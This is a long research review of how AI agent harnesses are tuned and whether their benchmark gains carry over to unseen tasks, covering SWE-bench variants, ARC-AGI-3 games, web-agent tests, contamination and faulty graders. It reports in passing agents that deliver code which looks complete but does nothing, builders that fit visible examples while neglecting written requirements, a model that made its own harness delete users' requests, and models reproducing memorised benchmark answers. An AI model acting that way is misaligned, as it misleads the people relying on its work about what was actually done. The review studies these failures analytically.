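Using DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, researchers ran harness searches on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software problems, then tested the results on DeepSWE v1.1, a benchmark of 113 programming tasks with no projects in common. Meta-Harness raised the score on the SWE-bench Pro tasks by 2.0 points but lowered the DeepSWE score from 73.2% to 69.0%.

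Meta-Harness turned 12.7% of all runs from failure to success and 16.8% from success to failure, a net loss of 4.1 percentage points. Without it, 26.8% of runs had failed and 73.2% had succeeded, so it fixed about 47% of the failures (r) and broke about 23% of the successes (q). With that r, it would have broken even at q = 0.47 × 0.268/0.732, or about 17%.

The condition gets stricter as agents improve. With the same rescue rate, an agent that succeeds half the time breaks even at q = 47%, while one that succeeds 90% of the time breaks even at about 5%. The same set of edits can therefore help a weak agent and hurt a strong one, even if it rescues the same share of failed runs and spoils the same share of successful runs for both.

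Models behave differently from run to run, so even rerunning an unchanged harness would turn some failures into successes and about as many successes into failures. The results of two other search methods in the comparison look much like that. Self-Harness rescued 13.3% of runs and spoiled 13.0%, and RRSI rescued 11.5% and spoiled 11.2%. The net gain is therefore a more reliable measure of a harness's effect than r or q alone.

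The researchers' own method, TransHarness, compares a successful and a failed run at the same task and writes a short piece of advice, rather than rewriting the whole harness. It also writes a trigger that determines when the agent sees the advice. A filter rejects triggers that fire almost everywhere, or more often in successful runs than in failed ones. A separate review rejects advice that depends on the original task's solution. For example, one early draft was to run the existing tests and fix any failures. The revised version was to fix only the failures that the agent's own change had caused and report the rest.

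TransHarness scored 76.4% on DeepSWE, a gain of 3.2 points. It turned about as many failures into successes as Meta-Harness did, but it turned successes into failures in only 9.7% of runs, which makes q about 13%. When the researchers kept the triggers but replaced the advice to reconsider with a prescribed correction, the score dropped to 65.5%, well below the base harness. This suggests that prescribed corrections transfer poorly.

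TransHarness's 3.2-point gain is uncertain, with a 95% interval from −2.4 to 8.8. The stronger evidence for it is that TransHarness improved scores in all 12 tested combinations of model, harness and benchmark, by 1.1 to 7.9 points. The evidence against Meta-Harness is weaker. The comparison evaluated only one Meta-Harness candidate, which is barely a search, and if the interval is as wide as TransHarness's, the 4.1-point loss could be due to chance. The result shows that a gain on one set of tasks can come with a loss on another, but not that Meta-Harness usually does harm.

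### Searches whose gains carried over

Other groups have found clearer transfer. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026, *Harness Compass*) showed the proposer 50 randomly chosen tasks from SWE-bench Verified and tested the resulting harness on the other 450. Their method, HarnessCompass, raised GPT-5.4's score from 54.0% to 66.0% on the 50 development tasks and from 51.6% to 60.4% on the held-out ones. AHE, the search method from the Terminal-Bench experiment, gained 9.0 points on the development tasks but only 3.1 on the held-out ones. The evolved HarnessCompass harness also raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score on the held-out tasks from 70.2% to 73.6%.

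HarnessCompass bars any edit that names a particular task, test or function, or that reacts to words found only in certain tasks. It would reject an instruction to make one piece of code accept one more value, but would allow an instruction to repair a shared function when several callers receive the same wrong value, because the agent can apply that instruction to code it has never seen.

Zhang, Zhou and colleagues added the method's parts one at a time. With the ban alone, the development score was 62.0% and the held-out score 58.4%. They then had the agent report difficulties using the harness and gave these reports to the proposer. The development score rose to 66.0%, but the held-out score fell to 55.8%. A developer watching only the development tasks would have seen a four-point improvement. Finally, they tuned code and written guidance separately and merged only the compatible edits.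 The development score stayed at 66.0%, and the held-out score rose to 60.4%.

However, SWE-bench Verified draws all its tasks from a dozen Python projects, so a random split leaves tasks from the same projects on both sides. Django alone supplies 231 of the 500 tasks. The experiment is therefore good evidence of transfer to new bugs in familiar projects, but much weaker evidence of transfer to new projects or other kinds of work.

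*Harmony Harness* (Yu, Miculicich and colleagues, 2026) tested more distant transfer. Its agents write code that must pass its tests and resist attacks. The search method stores general components separately from benchmark-specific ones, and can move components between the two groups. On a new benchmark, the agent loads only the general components.

Harmony Harness raised the security score on its development tasks from SecRepoBench by 36.6 points, and by 20.0 points on held-out tasks with unfamiliar types of crash. Meta-Harness, with the same two goals, gained 16.6 and 3.3 points. Each set had only about 30 tasks, so 3.3 points is a single task, and the exact share of its gain that each method kept on the held-out tasks means little. The results across benchmarks are more persuasive, because harnesses that Harmony Harness evolved on one of two security benchmarks improved the combined score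 on the other by 14.2 and 23.3 points, while those from Meta-Harness scored below the starting harness both times. Harmony Harness also gained 14.3 points on a third benchmark with 357 tasks and a different format, although the agent's code passed slightly fewer of the ordinary tests there.

*MemoHarness* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides weaker evidence. Its system keeps records of past successes and failures and uses them to adjust the harness for each new task. On 18 held-out Terminal-Bench tasks, it raised the score from 72.2% to 80.6%, a difference of one and a half tasks on average. The harness also raised the scores of six other models by 4 to 23 points without any new search. That consistency is encouraging, but all the models were tested on the same small benchmark, and the study reports no uncertainty intervals.

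When Huang and colleagues ran the Terminal-Bench version on six other test suites, three scores rose by 3 to 6 points and the others barely changed. The largest rise, on SWE-bench Pro, was from 70.6% to 76.5%, which matches a change from 12 to 13 correct answers out of 17. They call the transfer selective.

### What the successful searches have in common

The size of the adaptation gap does not by itself distinguish a good search from a bad one:

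| Search and study | Held-out tasks | Development gain | Held-out gain | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two self-revisions, Lehmann and Vahdati | Other ARC-AGI-3 games | 8.4 | 2.8 | 5.6 |
| AHE, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues | Other SWE-bench Verified tasks | 9.0 | 3.1 | 5.9 |
| HarnessCompass, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues | Other SWE-bench Verified tasks | 12.0 | 8.8 | 3.2 |
| Meta-Harness, Xia and colleagues | A different programming benchmark | 2.0 | −4.1 | 6.1 |
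| Meta-Harness, Yu and colleagues | Unfamiliar types of crash | 16.6 | 3.3 | 13.3 |
| Harmony Harness, Yu and colleagues | Unfamiliar types of crash | 36.6 | 20.0 | 16.6 |

Harmony Harness has the largest gap in the table and also by far the largest held-out gain. The gap measures how much a development score is inflated, but judging the harness also requires the held-out gain. The rows use different scoring scales and very different kinds of held-out tasks, so they don't form a ranking.

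The best-supported explanation for transfer is that task-specific material was kept out of the harness. HarnessCompass bans edits that add such material, TransHarness checks its advice for it, and Harmony Harness leaves its benchmark-specific parts behind. For HarnessCompass and TransHarness, experiments that removed or changed parts of the method support this explanation, though not conclusively.

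Using a separate set of tasks to choose the final harness can prevent a bad choice only if the set is large enough and the search has produced a harness worth choosing. MemoHarness used a separate set, as did Wang and colleagues in the Terminal-Bench experiment that found no gain, while HarnessCompass and Harmony Harness chose their harnesses on the development tasks.

Variety in the development tasks probably matters too. TransHarness drew on 11 software projects, and versions built from only 25 or 50 of its 100 source tasks made the agent worse on DeepSWE. Those versions also used somewhat different settings, so the smaller number of tasks may not fully explain the result. *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer* (Xu, 2026) went further by mixing tasks from five benchmarks in every round, ranging from terminal work to banking customer service. The same model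 solved the tasks and edited its own harness, which began as 49 lines of code.

On held-out tasks from the five benchmarks, two strong models gained 5.3 and 5.0 points on average, and the intervals for both gains exclude zero. GLM-5.3-Flash, a weaker model, gained 1.9 points. The weakest, GPT-5.6 Luna, lost 9.2 points. To save space, it had made the harness delete old parts of the conversation, including users' requests. Its agents then took longer because they lacked information, and Luna responded by deleting even more. Variety did not prevent this, and Xu's method did not compare new versions of the harness with old ones.

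GPT-5.6 Sol's evolved harness was also tested on five benchmarks that weren't used to develop it, and the average score was 12.5 points higher than with the original harness. Nearly all of that gain came from BrowseComp-Plus, where the score rose from 34% to 90%. The original harness had passed search results to the model in full, and they often exceeded its input limit and ended the run. The evolved harness shortened them. On the other four benchmarks, the average gain was 1.6 points, with an uncertainty interval that included zero.

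The repair transferred so well because it removed a fault that wasn't specific to any one benchmark. It only brought the agent level with a mature product, OpenAI's Codex, which scored 71.2% on the new benchmarks, compared with 70.9% for the evolved harness. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, Xu's search raised GPT-5.6 Sol by 18 points on held-out tasks, while Wang and colleagues' search gained nothing. Both started from simple harnesses, but Xu's lacked basics such as time limits for commands, which helps explain the difference. Some of the transfer in this field therefore comes from rediscovering ordinary engineering, and those improvements are useful but can be made only once.

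Agents that already work well are harder to improve. Xia and colleagues cite a HarnessOpt-Bench result in which an evolved version of a simple Python harness still scored below OpenCode, an established programming harness, on the same tasks with the same model. TransHarness improved several mature harnesses, but each gain on its own is hard to distinguish from chance.

### From above 90 to 9.9

The largest drop in this literature comes from a different kind of measurement. In *AgentSWE*, Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026) asked coding agents to build other agents from written requirements. The new agents that scored 90 or more out of 100 by the end of development averaged 9.9 on held-out cases.

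In the tasks behind this figure, a coding agent had to build a complete agent from scratch for a job such as operating a desktop or translating scientific PDFs. The coding agent received the full requirements and two example cases, and could test its work on those cases as often as its budget allowed. The researchers then ran the finished agent on six held-out cases. A language model graded the finished agent's output against a list of points drawn from the requirements, giving partial credit. An agent that failed to start, ran out of time or produced no readable result got zero for that case.

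Because the builder began with nothing, the drop of more than 80 points is in effect an adaptation gap with an initial score of zero. But the researchers wrote the held-out cases to cover requirements that the examples left out, so they were not a fresh sample of the same kind. An agent could handle the two examples perfectly and still lack most of what the customer had asked for. The figure also covers only the runs that did best on the examples, and that selection would widen the gap even if the held-out cases and the examples were equally hard.

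So the figure measures how often a builder satisfies the visible examples but neglects the written requirements. It does not mean that an agent scoring 90% on SWE-bench would score 10% on similar bugs. Neglecting the requirements still matters to anyone who delegates such work, since the builder could read every requirement that the hidden cases tested. Some of the delivered agents also had code that looked complete but did nothing when it ran. The problem extended beyond the runs with high development scores, since even the best builder averaged only 19.1 on these tasks.

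*AgentSWE* also includes five tasks that are more like the searches above. In these, the builder tried to improve a working agent for a benchmark such as Terminal-Bench, and the held-out tasks came from the same pool as the development tasks. The researchers measured each gain as a share of the gap between the original score and a perfect score, so raising an agent from 60 to 62 would count as 5%. No builder averaged more than 5%. Of the 25 runs, 13 scored better than the original agent, about as many as one would expect if the changes made no difference.

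## Tests on tasks the builders had not seen

When researchers use a program to tune a harness, they can hide some tasks from the program. It is too late to do this for most agents in use, because their builders have already had access to the whole public benchmark. Outsiders can still write new tasks or alter the old ones, and measure how far the score falls.

### Why scores fall on new tasks

An agent's score may fall on new tasks for at least four reasons. The new tasks may be harder. The model may have been trained on the old tasks or their answers, and this contamination would have raised the old score. The builders may have tailored the agent to the old tasks. A change of grader may also have lowered the score, which matters a great deal with web agents.

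Running a general harness on both sets of tasks, with the same model, helps to separate these causes. Take an invented example. A tailored agent scores 60% on the old tasks and 40% on the new ones, while a general agent scores 50% and 45%. Both agents use the same model and face the same tasks, so the general agent's loss of 5 points is an estimate of what difficulty and contamination cost together. Subtracting it from the tailored agent's loss leaves 15 points for tailoring:

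(60 − 40) − (50 − 45) = 15.

Put differently, the tailored agent led by 10 points on the old tasks and trails by 5 on the new ones.

The subtraction does not show how much of the general agent's 5-point drop came from difficulty and how much from contamination. Testing a model whose training ended before the old tasks were published would help separate the two, since it cannot have seen either set. The subtraction also assumes that harder tasks lower both agents' scores by the same number of points. If they lower both scores by the same proportion, the tailored agent would have lost 6 points to the harder tasks, not 5, and 14 would remain. This hardly matters here, but it can when the agents' scores are far apart.

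Chance is a bigger problem. With 300 tasks in each set, the standard error of the 15-point figure would be nearly 6 points if the four scores were independent. It is somewhat smaller in practice because both agents attempt the same tasks. Even so, a true effect of 5 points could easily go unnoticed.

### Harnesses built on three games

The ARC Prize Foundation ran something close to such a test before it released its benchmark of grid games. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how the foundation hired researchers to build general harnesses using three of the games, LS20, FT09 and VC33. The foundation then ran the harnesses on the full public set, which the builders had not been able to see. One harness, from a team at Duke University, let the model write Python code to search and process the record of its past actions. It solved all three development games in about as many actions as people needed.

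The foundation reports two results from the full set, both with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. On a variant of the game TR87, the model scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with the Duke harness. On BP35, it scored 0.0% with and without the harness. The foundation concludes that such harnesses' performance on games their builders have seen does not carry over to unseen games.

The two results do not support so strong a conclusion. Neither TR87 nor BP35 was among the three development games, so comparing them does not compare a seen game with an unseen one. The results show uneven transfer to new games, with a very large gain on TR87 and none on BP35. A clean test would compare the average gain on the three development games with the average gain on the other 22. If anything, the TR87 result is evidence against the foundation's reading, because a harness built on other games raised the model's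 score from zero to nearly full marks.

The zero on BP35 does not prove that the harness was too specialised either, because Opus 4.6 may have been too weak for that game. The Duke team's later paper, *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026), suggests that it was. *PRO-LONG* describes a harness on the same principle, which writes every action and resulting screen to a log that the model can search with code. With Anthropic's Fable 5, an allowance of 2,000 actions per game and the better of up to two runs, it averaged 97.4% over the 25 public games. No game can score above 100%, so BP35 must have scored at least 35%. Both the model and the harness had changed, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to the improvement.

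Across three frontier models, adding the log to an ordinary coding agent raised the average score by 18.0 points. All 25 games were public by then, so this is not a held-out result. But PRO-LONG's prompt is only about 30 lines long, and nearly all of it would apply to any game on a grid. Rodionov's specialised harness, with a prompt of around 600 lines, scored 45.1% with GPT-5.5, compared with 41.2% for PRO-LONG. If prompt length roughly indicates how much task-specific material a harness can contain, little of PRO-LONG's gain can come from such material.

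Fox and colleagues also tried the log on NetHack, an old dungeon game with different rules and thousands of moves. The agent played the same dungeon five times in a row. Its best result over the five games averaged 24.5% with the log and 13.5% without it using GPT-5.6, and 11.3% and 5.1% using the open model Kimi K3. The log made only a modest difference in the first game, when there was little history to search. Both versions of the agent received a prompt containing advice about NetHack. The searchable log therefore seems to transfer, at least between games that reward a long memory.

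### Hidden games

Harness builders cannot study the private games of ARC-AGI-3. But those games are harder than the public ones by design, so a lower score on them does not prove that a harness was tailored to the public games. Opus 4.6 scored 42.4% on the public games in PRO-LONG and 0.50% on private games in the foundation's plain set-up. Both the games and the harness differed between these two tests, so nobody can tell from the scores how much each contributed to the gap.

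In a 2026 contest on hidden games, the third-place entrant found that results on the public games did not reliably predict results on the leaderboard, according to ARC Prize. That entrant's best run had all of the harness's extra machinery switched off. The winners, Tufa Labs, reported that hand-crafted tools made their agent worse and that it did better when the model improvised. These are remarks by people who ran small open models, not controlled experiments, but they are what one would expect if additions to a harness tend to fit the games that builders can see.

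The strongest result on hidden games came in September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra scored up to 99.9% on private games that ARC Prize uses to test commercial models (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). Frontier models had scored below 1% six months earlier. In the Provider Adapter set-up, the harness kept the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations. In the Standard set-up, the model could carry forward only the notes it chose to write.

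| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

Neither harness contains strategies for the games, so the difference between their scores, 36 points at the maximum setting and 80 at the low one, shows that a harness can affect scores without being tailored to the games. These results are also the best evidence in this section for the view that agents have become more capable in general, because with the adapter the agent solved games that harness builders could not have prepared for. At the maximum setting, it used fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels.

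Even when the test games are hidden, a developer may have trained the model on large numbers of similar ones. ARC Prize believes that models were trained on similar tasks for its two earlier benchmarks, by accident or on purpose. Google's Gemini 3, for instance, correctly used those benchmarks' code for colours in its reasoning, although the prompt had not mentioned it. The private games of ARC-AGI-3 differ more from the public ones, which makes this kind of preparation harder. ARC Prize calls the result meaningful progress towards generalisation but not proof of general intelligence, since the games have fixed rules and clear goals.

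### Web agents on live sites

By early 2025, several companies claimed success rates close to 90% on WebVoyager, a benchmark of tasks on 15 live websites. In *An Illusion of Progress?*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2025) doubted that web agents were that good. They built Online-Mind2Web, which has 300 tasks on 136 popular websites. They ran six agents on it and had at least two people judge every attempt.

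OpenAI's Operator succeeded on 61.3% of the tasks and Anthropic's Claude Computer Use 3.7 on 56.3%. The other four agents scored between 28.0% and 30.7%. Three of those four, SeeAct, Browser Use and Agent-E, are different harnesses running on GPT-4o. SeeAct, the oldest, scored highest of the three, though its lead was well within what chance could produce. A year of work on newer harnesses had produced no visible gain over SeeAct on these tasks.

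To find out why WebVoyager scores were so high, Xue and colleagues wrote a very simple agent that types one query into Google, opens a result and checks whether the answer is there. It does nothing else on the site. They tried it on 100 tasks from each benchmark. Because nobody tailored it to either benchmark, it can serve as a crude version of the general agent in the invented example. The WebVoyager scores for OpenAI's and Anthropic's models come from a table kept by Wizwand.

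| Agent | WebVoyager | Online-Mind2Web | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's model, used in Operator | 87% | 61.3% | 26 |
| Claude 3.7 | 84.1% | 56.3% | 28 |
| Browser Use | close to 90% | 30.0% | about 60 |
| Search-only agent | 51% | 22% | 29 |

The two strongest agents' scores fell about as much as the search-only agent's. Harder tasks are enough to explain these losses, and the agents kept their order. Browser Use lost about 30 points more and went from level with Operator to half its score, which is the kind of pattern that tailoring an agent to a benchmark would produce.

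This result is not enough to show tailoring, though. Browser Use's WebVoyager score came from an automatic grader, which Xue and colleagues found often accepted false statements in an agent's final answer. Even their own grader, running on GPT-4o, gave Browser Use 40.1% on the new tasks, while human judges gave it 30.0%. They also stopped Browser Use after 25 steps and told the agents not to use Google, which the search-only agent did use. Any of these differences could account for a good part of the extra 30 points.

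Scores on Online-Mind2Web have since risen to the level of the earlier WebVoyager scores. Steel.dev's *Online-Mind2Web*, a table of published results last updated in April 2026, lists a commercial version of Browser Use first, at 97.0%. GPT-5.4 scored 93.0%, and an independent harness running Claude Opus 4.6 scored 90.5%. A large rise was to be expected because these models are much better than GPT-4o. But the 300 tasks have also been public since 2025, so builders can now tune on them as they could on WebVoyager's.

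The graders differ again as well. Browser Use reported its 97.0% using a judge of its own, and Steel.dev warns that the score is not directly comparable with OpenAI's. How much a judge can matter is clear from figures that the company Yutori published for four agents, including its own:

| Agent | Human judges | Automatic grader of Xue and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Yutori Navigator | 78.7% | 64.7% |
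| Gemini 2.5 Computer Use | 69.0% | 57.3% |
| Claude 4.0 | 61.0% | 47.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 55.0% | 59.3% |

Claude 4.5 ranks last when people judge the agents and second when the program does, so an agent's rank can change even if the tasks and harness stay the same.

The *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* itself ran 22 combinations of harness and model on the same tasks, and the highest score was 42.3%. Its models date from 2025, so this does not contradict the newer scores. But the set-up can change scores a lot even on one benchmark. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 38.3% there in Browser Use, compared with 56.3% when Xue and colleagues tested it in a different harness. Some of that gap may come from grading, since the automatic grader gave the second agent between 47% and 60%, depending on which model did the grading.

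Newer tests on live sites leave far more room for improvement. *ClawBench* (2026) has tasks on 144 live platforms that require the agent to change something, such as by submitting a form, instead of only finding information. The best score that Steel.dev lists for it is 33.3%, by Claude Sonnet 4.6. Without a control agent tested on both benchmarks, the gap between 97% and 33% does not show that the higher score is inflated, because tasks that change something may be harder.

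### The same sites, altered

Researchers can avoid much of this trouble by keeping the task and changing only the website. In *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026) wrote 519 tasks on seven websites that they host themselves. Each agent attempts every task twice with the same instruction and grading, once on the normal site and once on a version with a fault or complication that a competent user could get round. The altered site might be slow, contain a decoy record, or show a "Saved" message without saving anything. The grader checks only the final state of the site's data, so an agent cannot pass by claiming success.

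Six models in the Browser Use harness lost an average of 22.9 points on the altered sites. People lost 10.0 points on their first attempt and 5.7 when they repeated the task, so the alterations make the tasks harder for people too, but much less than for agents. In 75% of the agents' failures, the agent ended its run with a required change missing.

Yin and colleagues also ran three of the models in a second harness that shows them only screenshots, where the first gives them the page as text. The pass rates were:

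| Model | Text, normal sites | Text, altered sites | Screenshots, normal sites | Screenshots, altered sites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.1% | 44.5% | 28.1% | 13.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 61.3% | 35.1% | 10.2% | 5.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.5% | 31.6% | 33.7% | 15.8% |

The models ranked in the same order on the original and altered sites in both harnesses, including all six in the text harness. The order did change between harnesses. Of the three models compared in both, Opus came last with text and first with screenshots.

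Which harness in the table appears to cope better with change depends on whether losses are measured in points or as a proportion of the original score. The text agents lost more points (23 to 28, compared with 5 to 18 for the screenshot agents) but a smaller proportion of their original score (38% to 43%, compared with 45% to 53%).

Neither harness was made for these seven sites, so tailoring probably did not cause the losses. The losses are better described as a lack of robustness, much of which comes from the models accepting what a page displays without checking it. A harness might still fix some of this, for example by instructing the model to reload the page and check the result before finishing. That instruction would catch many of the false "Saved" messages and would be useful on almost any website.

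*SCAFFOLD* (2026) comes closer to a test of tailoring, because it alters WebArena itself and compares three agents that build reusable skills from past attempts. The researchers randomly rearranged the hidden labels that programs use to find buttons and fields on a page. This breaks any routine that relies on memorised labels but changes nothing a person would see. They also added delays of up to three seconds before each action, and ran the tasks again a week later. The researchers' own agent lost at most 2.1 points, while SkillWeaver and SkillRL lost 3.6 to 4.4.

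If the tasks are still equally difficult, these agents gained only a few points from memorised page details. That is reassuring, but the change did not affect the web addresses and known shop restrictions that an agent like STeP relies on in its prompts. Redesigned sites would test such an agent better. *TimeWarp* (2026) provides several versions of the same sites, in older and newer designs, that could be used for this. In one version of its news site, for example, a user has to click an icon before the search box appears.

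Two other studies report larger losses. *WAREX* (2025) introduced realistic network and site faults into WebArena, WebVoyager and a third benchmark, and found that the agents released for those benchmarks performed far worse. *StressWeb* (2026) found that agents did worst when the rules of interaction changed, so that a familiar control no longer did what it usually does. The agents then repeated the same invalid action without revising their plan. This habit probably comes more from the models' training on ordinary websites than from a harness.

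### Software agents on newer issues

New bug reports arrive every day, so a software benchmark can be renewed from the same kind of source as the original. Zhang, He and colleagues (2025) automated this in *SWE-bench Goes Live!*. Their program collects resolved issues from popular Python projects, and an agent sets up a working copy of each project as it was at the time. The program keeps an issue only if at least one test fails before the human fix and passes after it, with the same results in repeated runs. The first release of SWE-bench-Live had 1,319 tasks from 93 projects, all from issues opened in 2024 or later. By late 2025 the benchmark had grown to 1,565 tasks from 164 projects, according to *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025).

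The researchers tested three harnesses, OpenHands, SWE-agent and Agentless, each with four models. OpenHands with Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, in line with the rankings on SWE-bench Verified. When the researchers ran that pair in the same way on both benchmarks, it solved 43.20% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks and 19.25% of the new ones. They suggest that agents and models may be overfitting to the older benchmark.

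The agent solved 22.96% of the new issues from projects that SWE-bench also uses and 18.89% of those from other projects. The difference of 4 points is small enough to be chance. Familiarity with SWE-bench's dozen projects, whether in the model or in the harness, therefore explains little of the fall, most of which appears even on new issues from those projects.

The remaining explanations are memorised issues, tailoring to particular tasks, and a difference in the tasks. The last is a serious possibility, because annotators removed unclear and unfairly tested tasks from SWE-bench Verified, whereas no person checks the tasks in SWE-bench-Live. An issue that leaves out something its tests require will lower every agent's score. OpenHands is a fairly general harness, so there is no particular reason to blame tailoring for most of the 24 points, but results from a single pair of agent and model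 cannot rule it out.

In *SWE-rebench*, Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues (2025) aimed to compare models without differences between harnesses affecting the scores. They were concerned that builders develop and tune SWE-bench harnesses on subsets of the benchmark, which risks overfitting, even unintentionally. Their benchmark began with 294 recent tasks from 169 projects. They run every model themselves, five times, in the same minimal harness with identical prompts. They keep adding new tasks, so they can test a model on issues newer than the model.

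They compare the results with scores on SWE-bench Verified and conclude that contamination may have inflated some models' scores. The design suits this claim about models, because if two models in the same harness face the same new tasks and one model's score falls much further, the difficulty of the tasks alone is unlikely to explain the gap. The design cannot measure how much a tailored harness contributes, because it does not include one.

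Task quality is a problem here too. Badertdinov and colleagues trained a language model to predict human annotators' judgements for SWE-bench Verified. It agreed with them 79% of the time on whether an issue was clear, but only 67% of the time on whether the tests checked the fix fairly, where always giving the more common answer would have been right 56% of the time. If scores fall from Verified to the new tasks, some of the drop may therefore come from tests that reject good patches.

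### Other languages, reworded issues and private code

Kapoor and colleagues proposed testing SWE-bench agents on languages other than Python, and many benchmarks now do this. SWE-bench Multilingual has 300 tasks in nine languages. *Agentic Software Issue Resolution with Large Language Models* (2025) also lists two sets from February 2026, one with 500 tasks from 34 Rust projects and one with 50 tasks from a single mobile app. *SWE-rebench V2* (2026) extends the automatic collection of tasks beyond Python.

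It is hard to tell whether a score on tasks the builders had not seen represents a drop in performance. In November 2026, Android Developers' *Leaderboard Archive* listed Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 40.0%, with an interval of 24% to 56%, on 30 Android development tasks run in Claude Code, a general programming harness. A lower score on these tasks than on Python tasks could mean that the model knows Android less well or that the Android tasks are longer, and neither has to do with the harness.

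Comparing harnesses within the new language is more informative, and the earlier results of Soni and colleagues allow this. On JavaScript issues with images, the same Claude model solved more than twice as many in OpenHands-Versa as in SWE-agent. SWE-agent was developed on Python repairs, so its tools may have been poorly suited to JavaScript. But OpenHands-Versa can also view images and browse the web, which helps with these issues in any language. A fair estimate of the effect of tailoring would also need both agents' scores on comparable Python tasks.

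Rewording an issue while leaving the code and tests unchanged is in principle a cleaner experiment than any of these. The bug is as hard to fix as before, so if the new text contains the same information, a drop in score must come from reliance on the old wording. The model might remember the original report, or the harness might be designed for reports in a certain form. Running two harnesses on both versions would distinguish these two causes. Keeping the information the same is difficult, because a typical user's report is shorter than a carefully written issue, and a shorter report can make the bug harder to find.

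*SWE-Bench Pro* (2025) does rewrite its issues, but in the opposite direction. People expanded each description until it specified everything that the tests require. Since the tasks are new as well, scores on them cannot isolate the effect of the wording. The benchmark's more important feature for this question is its division into three parts:

| Part | Tasks | Source | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|---|
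| Public | 731 | Open-source projects | Everyone |
| Commercial | 276 | Private code from start-ups | Only the organisers, who publish the scores |
| Held-out | 858 | Other open-source projects, chosen to resemble the public part | Only the organisers, who keep it for testing overfitting |

Scores on the commercial part are valuable because models are very unlikely to have trained on that code, and builders cannot tune on it. But a start-up's product differs from an open-source library, so an agent may do worse there only because the work is less familiar or harder. The held-out part is the better check on overfitting because its tasks resemble the public ones and are probably about as hard. A clear gap between those two scores would point to contamination or tailoring. Broken tasks, which the next section discusses, could distort the comparison if they are more common in one part.

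The parts contain too few tasks for either comparison to detect small amounts of tailoring. For an agent that solves about half the tasks, chance alone would often produce a gap of up to 5 points between the public and held-out parts, and up to 7 between the public and commercial parts.

### Which losses belong to the harness

Very few of these losses can be confidently attributed to a tailored harness. The clearest case is the extra 2 points or so that two agents lost on WebArena when the hidden page labels changed, and even that attribution depends on how the agents store their skills. Browser Use lost an extra 30 points on live websites, which may also be due to tailoring, but the grader and the step limit changed along with the tasks.

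A tailored harness is unlikely to explain other losses, and cannot explain some of them. The agents that failed on altered websites used general harnesses. SWE-rebench uses the same minimal harness for every model, so differences between models there come from the models or from how well each suits that harness. The harness certainly caused the 36-point gap between GPT-6 Astra's two scores on private games, but neither harness was fitted to the games.

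The 24-point fall on SWE-bench-Live remains unexplained. Like most of these studies, the comparison changed the tasks but not the harness, so there is no second harness's fall to compare it with. Zhang, He and colleagues already have scores on the new issues for Agentless, whose fixed steps follow SWE-bench closely, and for the more general OpenHands, each run with the same four models. Running all of these combinations on the old tasks under the same conditions would show whether the specialised harness's scores fall more between the old tasks and the new.

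## Audits for memorised answers and faulty grading

On one public leaderboard, a general-purpose agent trailed a harness built for an airline customer-service benchmark by 13 points on tasks that involve the benchmark's database. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (Liu, 2026) traced the gap to the grader rather than to the specialised harness. The general agent often ended its conversations in a way that never triggered grading, so the software scored only about half of its attempts and stored the rest as failures. When Liu graded the rest by the benchmark's own rule, without changing or rerunning either agent, the overall gap closed.

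Faulty grading and memorised answers can each raise or lower a score as much as tailoring does. Auditors have looked for both, most thoroughly in the software benchmarks.

### Tests that reject correct fixes

In February 2026, OpenAI announced that it had stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark it helped create in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because its o3 model did not solve them consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked every flaw they reported.

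The auditors found serious flaws in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). In 49 of these, the tests required code details that a correct fix doesn't need. In 26, the tests checked for functions that the task description did not mention. The other seven had assorted problems.

The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI audited, which it picked because a strong model found them difficult, and unfair tests are one reason for difficulty. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of the whole benchmark, and there may be more among the 362 that OpenAI did not audit. The flaws OpenAI counted mostly make correct solutions fail, although *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites the finding as evidence that wrong solutions can pass. If no agent could pass those 82 tasks, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, up only six points in six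 months, so part of the slowdown may have come from a shortage of fair tasks left to solve.

Many of the unfair tests require a name or value that only someone who had seen the original fix would know. One task is to add type hints to the diagrams that a Python tool draws. Its tests import a helper function called get_annotation, but the description never mentions that name, so a correct fix that uses another name fails. *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) gives another example, from the web framework Django. The issue describes a crash when a user enters a year outside the allowed range, but a fix passes the test only if it returns the exact text "0-0-0", which the issue never mentions.

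Tests like these favour agents that reproduce the maintainers' details. The score would look the same whether a model remembered those details from training or a harness builder learned them from the error messages in failed runs and wrote them into a prompt. The second would be a very narrow form of tailoring.

OpenAI first suspected that GPT-5.2 had memorised answers when it solved 31 tasks that OpenAI staff considered almost impossible. Those tasks accounted for 6.2 points of its score. In one, the tests required a parameter called edit_only, and GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had added it in about version 4.1. The score may be less than 6.2 points too high, because the model may have guessed some of the required names from a project's conventions, and under fair tests it might have passed many of the same tasks without remembering anything.

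### What the models remembered

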